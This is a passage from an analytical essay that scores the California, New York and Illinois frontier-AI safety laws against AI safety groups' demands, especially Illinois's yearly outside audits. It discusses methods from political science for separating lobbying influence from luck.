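The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The details come from the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version that predates final passage. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The company must give the auditor unredacted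 documents, but may require the auditor to read them on company premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The audit covers the section of the act that requires a company to follow its own safety plan, so it meets the full demand on the audit scale. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the bill as it went to the governor and includes the yearly audits. The auditor checks compliance and does not have to judge whether a model is safe, so a company that follows a weak plan could get a clean report.

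The next table compares the three state laws on the eight demands in the RAISE Act as introduced. For each demand, it places the safety groups' position at 100 and having no law at 0, so each score equals the value assigned to the outcome.

| Demand | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Outside audits | 0 | 0 | 100 |
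| Ban on releases with unreasonable risk | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Definition of an incident | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Highest fine | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Whistleblowers | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Companies covered | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mean | 44 | 44 | 63 |

Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Senate, told City & State that his state had "passed now the strongest law in the country". On these eight demands, New York's law ties with California's, because its lack of a whistleblower clause offsets its faster deadline. If the new office is counted as a ninth demand, New York stays at 44 and California falls to 39, so his claim depends on how much the office matters.

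Illinois is ahead mainly because of the audits. California already protected whistleblowers and required the plan, and New York's 72-hour deadline was due to start in 2027. Compared with those existing duties, SB 315 adds 100 points on audits and none on the other criteria, an average gain of about 13 points.

At the end of 2025, the demand for audits would have scored 0 in all three states. Less than a year after Hochul signed the RAISE Act, it scores 100 in Illinois and still 0 in California and New York. Those zeros understate what the safety groups have gained in the two states. Illinois will require largely the same companies that California and New York regulate to hire auditors, and the companies will publish the reports online.

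New York may follow Illinois in requiring outside audits. In May 2026, Gounardes introduced S10373 (New York State Senate, 2026), which would add a yearly audit requirement to the RAISE Act. From 2029, companies could use only state-accredited auditors, a safeguard Illinois lacks.

### Companies on the same side as the safety groups

OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, while trade groups opposed it. A year earlier in California, Anthropic had endorsed a bill without audits, and OpenAI had opposed it. The Secure AI Project wanted outside checks. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, complained that "the AI companies grade their own homework", according to a second-hand quotation in anintent's *Illinois SB 315 Frontier AI Audits*.

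If the two companies' support extended to the audit clause, their position on audits is 100, and they score +100, the same as the safety groups. A trade group that wanted no audits scores −100. The usual contrast between safety groups and industry would then not hold in Illinois, and an average for "industry" would hide the split between the companies and the trade group. But general support for a bill is weak evidence of a company's position on any one clause. A company might accept yearly audits to get the same rules in several states, or because it already pays for similar checks. A careful coder would look for a letter that discusses the audits before entering 100.

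### Where Illinois got its wording

The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as modelled on the laws in California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of both. SB 315 also takes wording from a third source, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators cut down and then passed.

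| Part of SB 315 | Earlier text it follows | Main change in Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident | SB 53 and S8828 | Almost none |
| Yearly audit | RAISE Act as introduced | Later start and rules on auditors' independence |
| Contents of an incident report | RAISE Act, March and June 2025 | Different agencies receive it |
| Disclosure statement and fees | S8828 | Renewal every year instead of every two |
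| Fines of $1 million and $3 million | S8828 | Also apply if a company skips the audit |

The audit clause in Illinois's law is its closest match with the RAISE Act as introduced. Both texts require a developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". Both require a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and both list the lead auditor's signature as the last item in the audit report. Some of this language may predate the RAISE Act, since SB 1047 also required yearly compliance audits.

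Illinois softened the clause in places. New York's version would have given the Attorney General the unredacted report on request, but Illinois lets the company redact the copy it hands over. New York's auditor would have had to report any instance of noncompliance, while the Illinois auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" and describes "material deviations".

The New York and Illinois texts share mistakes, which are harder to attribute to a common legal template than similar wording is. In New York's section on disclosure statements, a passage about a developer's shareholders refers to "such owner", though the section has not mentioned an owner. The Illinois section has the same error in the same place. Both texts also set a penalty for operating a "large frontier model", a term neither defines. They define "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", and someone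 in New York seems to have combined the two terms.

SB 315's drafters did not always copy the stricter text. The law requires safety plans to describe how a company "approaches" its risks, which is California's word, and leaves out New York's "in detail". The drafters also took California's whistleblower clause, which covers only employees who work on safety risks, because New York's final law had no such clause.

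The audit clause that New York legislators rejected scores 0, which understates its value because the clause supplied the wording for a law in another state. This borrowing also means that the three state laws are not independent tests of what safety groups can achieve.

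## Telling influence from luck

On an illustrative coding, Encode scores +60 on California's SB 53 and +58 on New York's RAISE Act. Both laws might have contained the same provisions even if Encode had closed in 2024. To separate influence from luck, an analyst has to estimate what legislators would have done without the group, which the score does not measure.

### Power, luck and decisiveness

The political philosopher Brian Barry distinguished luck from decisiveness in a 1980 article, quoted in *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005). He defined luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying" and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. Suppose a bill on safety plans has a 60% chance of passing if a safety group does nothing and a 70% chance if the group lobbies. The group's luck is 0.6 and its decisiveness is 0.1. If the bill passes, the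 group scores +100 whether or not its lobbying made the difference.

Barry measures power by how much opposition an actor can overcome. A group that can tip a vote only when legislators are evenly split is decisive on that vote but not very powerful. Having a powerful friend with similar interests doesn't make an actor powerful either. If Mexico's interests match those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

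In *Rational Choice and Political Power*, Dowding argues that many groups with a reputation for power are merely lucky because of the way society is structured. He calls this systematic luck. Capitalists are his main example. Elections and short time horizons keep governments from moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists get what they want without having to act. He suggests telling power from luck by looking at what happens when somebody challenges a group's interests, because only powerful groups can respond.

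Lukes and Haglund reject most of this. They argue that capitalists constrain politicians simply by running their businesses, because governments' electoral prospects depend on how capitalists behave, and that this is power even if nobody intends it. They also object that luck explains nothing when the same people keep winning, because political choices created the institutions that favour them. Barry also disagreed with Dowding, who replied to him in *Resources, power and systematic luck* (2003).

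The dispute affects how an analyst should treat companies. If a company gets a mild law because the governor fears losing its investment, it has influence in the sense used so far, but Dowding might call it systematically lucky. This problem hardly arises for safety groups, which have no investment to withdraw, but they can still be systematically lucky in another way, because the European Commission's own interest in regulating helps any group that asks it for new rules.

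### What random outcomes would score

It is tempting to treat any score above zero as a sign of some influence. Suppose, however, that the reversion point is 0 and the outcome falls at random, with every point from 0 to 100 equally likely whatever anybody does. A group at 100 scores O, so it averages +50. A group at 50 scores 50 − |50 − O|. Its average distance from the outcome is 25, so it averages +25. For a group at any position x, the average is:

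2x − x²/100 − 50

An actor at x = 0 scores −50 on average. The average rises with x and passes zero at about x = 29, so any group that asks for more than that can expect a positive score by chance alone.

The three-value scale for AI laws has the same property. If 0, 50 and 100 are equally likely, a group that asks for the full form of a duty averages +50, and one that asks for the weaker form averages about +17. The Future of Life Institute's mean on the EU chapter is +50, equal to its average under random outcomes. Encode asked for three full duties and two weaker ones in SB 53, so it would average about +37 under random outcomes. It would score +60 or more by chance about one time in eight.

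Legislators don't choose laws at random and often leave things as they are. Dür and colleagues report that the outcome was within 10 points of the reversion point on 27% of their issues. A random draw would put it there about 10% of the time when the reversion point is 0. Adjusting the benchmark to match the 27% only lowers the average for a group at 100 from 50 to a little over 40.

### Why a pattern across groups does not rule out luck

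Dür and colleagues, citing Mahoney, argue that luck alone should not produce a statistically significant link between an actor's type and its success. That is true of random luck, which falls on businesses and charities alike. But luck in Barry's sense depends on what an actor wants, and different types of actor want different things, so it could produce such a link.

Their data illustrate the problem. If outcomes were random, an actor at the median business position (27) would average −3, and one at the median citizen group position (100) would average +50. This 53-point gap, which arises without any lobbying, is about twice the 27-point gap they observed. The comparison is rough because one median stands in for many positions. If half of the citizen groups were at 100 and the other half were spread evenly along the scale, the groups' random average would be 33, which is still above their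 actual mean of 25.

Shared preferences can produce the same kind of pattern. If a legislature's majority wants the law at 70 on every issue and ignores all lobbyists, safety groups at 100 will score +70 each time and companies at 0 will score −70. Over fifty such issues, a strong link between lobbyist type and success would show up in any significance test, even though no lobbyist influenced the law.

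In the main regression, an actor's score fell by 0.84 points for every point of distance between its position and the European Commission's. Groups close to the Commission may have persuaded it, or they may simply have agreed with it. A significant link makes it unlikely that the result is all coding noise, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

### When a low score hides influence

The opposite error occurs when a group works hard to prevent something worse. Dür discusses this under the name counteractive lobbying, which means lobbying to offset an opponent's lobbying. The error is easier to see if the analyst adds a fourth number to the usual three: C, the place where the law would have landed without the group. The attainment score then splits into two parts:

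s = (|x − RP| − |x − C|) + (|x − C| − |x − O|)

The first bracket is luck, meaning the change that would have happened anyway, and the second is influence. The table gives five invented cases for a group at 100.

| Case | RP | C | O | Score | Luck | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The governor had already promised the rule | 0 | 100 | 100 | +100 | +100 | 0 |
| The group persuaded an undecided legislature | 0 | 0 | 100 | +100 | 0 | +100 |
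| The group stopped a repeal | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | −50 | +50 |
| The group saved part of a strong rule | 100 | 0 | 50 | −50 | −100 | +50 |
| The group's campaign provoked a veto | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 | +50 | −50 |

A group that scores −50 can have more influence than one that scores +100. A group can also harm its own cause without the score reflecting it, as in the last row.

In New York, a low score hides somebody's influence. The deadline for reporting incidents scores 0 when measured from the June 2025 text, because both that text and the final one set it at 72 hours. But Governor Hochul had offered 15 days. If her offer would otherwise have become law, C was 50, and whoever persuaded her to drop it had an influence of +50 on that issue. The known record points to the legislators who negotiated with her, but it doesn't establish whether Encode or another group encouraged them to hold firm.

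Nobody can observe C. The remedies that follow are all ways of estimating it.

### Comparing with groups that did not lobby

Scores on a single issue cannot separate influence from luck, even when a group that lobbied is compared with one that wanted the same thing and did not. Both groups face the same reversion point and the same outcome, so they always get the same score. For example, a group that wanted 72-hour reporting in New York but did not lobby for it scores the same as Encode.

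The analyst has to compare issues or places instead. For example, they could find several states where a safety group lobbied for a duty and several where it held the same position but did not lobby, and compare the laws. But groups with few staff will pick the states where they think they can win. If a group lobbies where a bill has a 60% chance and skips the states where it has a 20% chance, its success rate will be 40 points higher in the states where it lobbied, even if its lobbying has no effect. The analyst would need pairs of states with similar legislatures, or states the group skipped for a reason unrelated to its chances, such as a staff member's illness.

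Junk and Hanegraaff designed the survey in *Are active lobbyists more satisfied with policy outcomes than free riders* to make this kind of comparison. They sampled interest groups in nine European countries, whether or not the groups had lobbied on Covid policy, and asked about both influence and satisfaction. The first wave followed the outbreak in 2020 and the second came a year later. A free rider, in their sense, benefits from lobbying that other organisations pay for. Free riding complicates the comparison because the success of a group that did not lobby may result from an ally's influence.

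*Structural lobbying power* (2026), a study in the *Policy Studies Journal*, examined how well interest groups do when they hardly lobby. It used a survey of group leaders in eight European polities during the pandemic, covering Covid and other policies. Larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted, even when they lobbied little. On Covid policies, business groups and economically important sectors also did better. The study interprets this as structural power, meaning that decisions automatically favour some economically important interests.

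These are leaders' perceptions of how far policy matched their goals, not scores from legal texts, and leaders of large organisations may be more inclined to see policy as going their way. If the pattern is real, some organisations have a high C to begin with. An analyst comparing an AI company's score with a safety group's would then have to allow for what the company would have got without lobbying. The survey can't show whether safety groups have any such advantage, but they probably have little of the kind it describes, because they are small and economically unimportant.

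### Controlling for other causes

Researchers with enough cases can use regression to control for some rival causes, the most important being what lawmakers already wanted. Dür and colleagues left the positions of the Council and the Parliament out of their main models because they assume that lobbying shapes those positions. When they added these positions, groups scored lower the further they were from each institution, but business still trailed citizen groups by about as much as before.

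Their reason for leaving the positions out applies more strongly to AI laws. Governor Newsom endorsed safety protocols in his message vetoing SB 1047, a year before he signed SB 53. If his 2024 statement counts as his prior position, Encode's +100 on safety plans looks like luck, since he wanted them anyway. But he was responding to a bill that Encode had co-sponsored. If the campaign for SB 1047 changed his mind, controlling for his statement removes the influence the analyst is trying to measure. She should therefore use a position from before the campaign began, if she can find one.

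Public opinion also makes it hard to tell influence from luck. De Bruycker and Colli (2023), in *Affluence, congruence, and lobbying success in EU climate policy*, studied six climate issues covered by EU opinion polls. They combined the polls with expert surveys of lobbyists and 737 statements in eight news outlets. Groups were more likely to get what they wanted if the public agreed with them or if they had more money. Money helped a group make use of public support, but only up to a point.

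De Bruycker and Colli treat public agreement as a passive resource that a group benefits from but does not control. They note that institutions that have commissioned a poll may be reacting to the poll rather than to the groups whose side is popular. A safety group that asks for popular rules will then have a high C. Controlling for public opinion is safer than controlling for a governor's views, because earlier research they cite suggests that individual groups have little power over public opinion. An analyst would still want a poll that was taken before the campaign and asks about the specific duty, because support for "regulating AI" is weak evidence of support for yearly audits.

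Allies are the third thing to control for. Dür and colleagues counted how many organisations took roughly the same side as each actor. Surprisingly, actors with more organisations on their side did not score higher, and in some models they scored slightly lower. Perhaps large coalitions form on the issues that are hardest to win. *Party Collaboration as a route to Advocacy success*, a survey of 478 advocates on 50 issues in five countries, found no higher attainment among advocates who worked with political parties. The number of allies a safety group has is therefore not an adequate measure of how much help it had. The analyst also needs to know which of them could have secured the provision alone.

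### Timing and demands that nobody else made

A group can't have caused a decision that came before its demand. For example, the Secure AI Project can't cite its letter supporting SB 53 as the reason audits were added to the bill in July 2025, because the letter did not ask for them and the committee proposed them itself.

Being the first to propose a rule is weak evidence of influence. *Interessevaretagelse i stresstest*, Junk's Danish essay on lobbying during the pandemic, reports that organisations gained from reacting quickly. But the organisations the pandemic hit hardest also mobilised faster, and politicians contacted them for advice. Some early lobbyists may have got their way because officials already meant to help them. Likewise, a safety group may have proposed a rule first because a friendly legislator had asked it for ideas.

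Timing tests work best over short periods. If a provision was missing from a draft on Monday, a group sent its wording on Tuesday and the provision appeared on Friday, few other things will have changed in between. If the two drafts are a year apart, an election, a scandal or a new model could also explain the change.

The other promising approach is to examine demands that nobody else made. If only a safety group asked for a rule, and lawmakers had shown no interest in it, luck is a less likely explanation for its success. This is also close to Barry's test of power, since the group had little help in overcoming opposition. There are few clear cases in the laws. Microsoft and OpenAI also favoured the customer checks that safety groups wanted in the EU, and those checks failed anyway. The EU's computation threshold is a possible case, because negotiators lowered it in the last days of talks,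 towards the figure that Riesgos Catastróficos Globales had requested. An analyst would first have to show that no government or member of Parliament had wanted a lower threshold for their own reasons.

A search limited to solitary demands also misses one of the main ways lobbying works. *How Lobbying Matters* (2025), a review of recent research, lists three: exchanging money for access and influence, persuading officials with information, and mobilising citizens or coalitions. Safety groups have often worked in coalitions, as they did on both California bills. A coalition may succeed through its members' joint effort, but still have succeeded if any one member had been absent. Measuring each member's influence by removing only that member then gives zero, although the coalition's influence is large.

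### Why five texts cannot support a regression

Dür and colleagues ran their main regression on 853 observations from 91 issues in 59 proposals, whereas the AI laws provide only five texts. A model with an intercept and four controls, such as the governor's prior position, public opinion, company support and the party in power, would fit five texts perfectly even if none of the controls had any effect, because it has as many parameters as cases.

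Scoring seven issues in each text gives 35 rows, which looks better. But rows from the same law share a legislature, a governor and a political moment. A standard formula converts them into an equivalent number of independent rows:

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of rows, m is the number of rows per law, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same law. With ρ = 0.5, the 35 rows are equivalent to 35/4, or about nine, independent rows. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to five.

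The formula assumes that the laws are independent, but the state laws are not. New York's final act took much of its text from California's law, and Illinois took text from both. Comparing the three states on eight demands gives 24 codes, but only about eleven distinct results. California accounts for eight, New York differs from California on two (the reporting deadline and whistleblowers), and Illinois adds one that neither of the others has, on audits. Treating the codes as 24 separate results would make any pattern look far more certain than it is. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, because societies that borrowed a custom from each other are not separate evidence about what causes it.

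When one state copies a clause from another, the analyst should also find out whether a safety group helped bring it there. Safety groups deserve no credit if Illinois legislators copied a clause without help, but they do if a group promoted it from one state to the next. A regression can't distinguish these cases, but a good interview might.

Safety groups lobbied on all five texts, so the analyst cannot measure the effect of lobbying by comparing them. Adding more cases of the same kind would not solve this problem. She would need AI bills on which no safety group worked.

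### Three measures of the same lobbyists

An analyst who distrusts attainment scores could ask people which groups were influential. Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi (2021), in *Lobbying Influence*, tested whether the two approaches agree. They surveyed 680 organisations active in Swiss energy policy and received 312 usable responses. Each respondent rated its own influence on a six-point scale and named other organisations it considered influential. An organisation's reputational influence was the number of times others named it.

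The study measured attainment using two official consultations on energy and climate bills, in which organisations had answered multiple-choice questions. It compared their answers on 44 items with the versions parliament passed and recorded each as a match or a mismatch. The comparison was possible for 216 of the organisations, and 61% of the answers matched.

Self-rated and reputational influence agreed modestly. Neither had much to do with attainment. The measures also gave opposite answers on whether money helps:

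| Measure | Change for each step up in political budget |
|---|---|
| Self-rated influence | Up 0.23 points on the six-point scale |
| Reputational influence | Expected mentions up by more than half |
| Attainment | Odds of a match down about 5% |

The steps are seven budget bands, from under 5,000 to over 1 million Swiss francs. The results were much the same for the 182 organisations with data on all three measures. The negative link with attainment is the least secure result, because it disappeared when the researchers used staff numbers or total budget instead of political budget.

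Oeri and colleagues offer two explanations for that negative link. Richer organisations may rely more on public campaigns, which may work badly. Or officials may have written the first drafts to suit richer organisations, so that parliament's changes could only make the drafts less favourable to them. In the second case, the score would leave out influence exercised before the measurement began, though a survey respondent could take it into account. Democratic Audit's *For lobbyists, money doesn’t buy policy* (2013) describes another project, which used three measures of influence and found that money alone did not make organisations more successful, though it was linked to certain tactics.

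Differences between the measures do not show that one is right and the others are wrong. More than half of the Swiss organisations received no mentions, so a reputation survey gives little information about small groups. An organisation known for its campaigns may also attract mentions that a quiet, effective one does not. If people in Sacramento named Encode as the most influential safety group, that would be a reason to look more closely at what Encode did, but it would not confirm Encode's score on SB 53, because the survey and the score measure different things.

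### Tracing the Illinois audit clause

Arts and Verschuren proposed a more systematic combination in 1999. Their EAR method, which Dür describes, is named after its three sources: the actor's own perception of its influence (ego), the perceptions of other key players (alter), and the researcher's analysis, which traces the process. The researcher uses the group's claims to decide where to look, then uses other people's accounts and the documents to help decide whether to believe those claims.

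The yearly audit in Illinois's SB 315 is a good test case for telling influence from luck. SB 315 is the only one of the five texts that fully meets a demand for outside audits, and the provision scores +100 for a group such as the Secure AI Project, which wanted outside checks. A safety group may have persuaded the sponsor to require audits, the sponsor may have wanted them already, or support for the bill from OpenAI and Anthropic may have made them politically possible. Each explanation would leave different evidence.

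| Source | If a safety group caused the clause | If it would have been there anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Successive drafts | Audits first appear after the group proposed them | Audits appear before any contact with the group |
| The group's emails and letters | It sent a clause, or arguments for one, to the sponsor's office | It praised a clause already in the bill |
| The sponsor and drafting staff | They had planned no audit, or only an internal one | They had settled on outside audits and needed wording |
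| The companies' lobbyists | They accepted audits once the sponsor would not drop them | They offered audits themselves, perhaps in return for uniform rules |
| Trade groups opposed to the bill | They remember the safety group blocking attempts to remove audits | They remember the sponsor or the companies doing so |

The emails and drafts matter most, because people had no reason to write them for a later researcher. Among the interviews, those with opponents are especially useful, because a trade group has less reason to flatter the safety group than the safety group's own director does. But the trade group may exaggerate the safety group's strength to alarm its own members.

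The analyst can start with the wording of SB 315's audit clause, which closely follows the one that New York's legislators had dropped. The drafters of SB 315 were evidently willing to copy from public texts, and they could have found the older clause on the New York legislature's website. But somebody had to know that an earlier version with audits existed, so it is worth asking whether anyone who had worked on the New York bill was in touch with Illinois. The analyst should also check whether the clause was in SB 315 before May 2026, when a New York senator revived the idea in a new bill to require audits.

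Finding a group's wording in the law does not show how much influence the group had. If the sponsor had already decided on yearly outside audits and asked the Secure AI Project to draft the clause, C is 100 and the group's influence on this issue is zero, even if it wrote every word. If the sponsor had planned to let companies check themselves, C is 50 and the influence is +50. The influence is the full +100 only if there would otherwise have been no audit.

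The sources may well disagree. Dür raises this problem for any combination of methods but offers no rule for resolving it. Suppose the group says there would have been no audit without it, the sponsor remembers planning an internal one, and a company's lobbyist says the company had offered outside audits from the start. If the documents don't show which account is right, the analyst should report the group's influence as somewhere between 0 and +100, alongside the undisputed score of +100 for how far the legislation meets the group's position. Dür also warns that gathering so much evidence leaves time for fewer cases.
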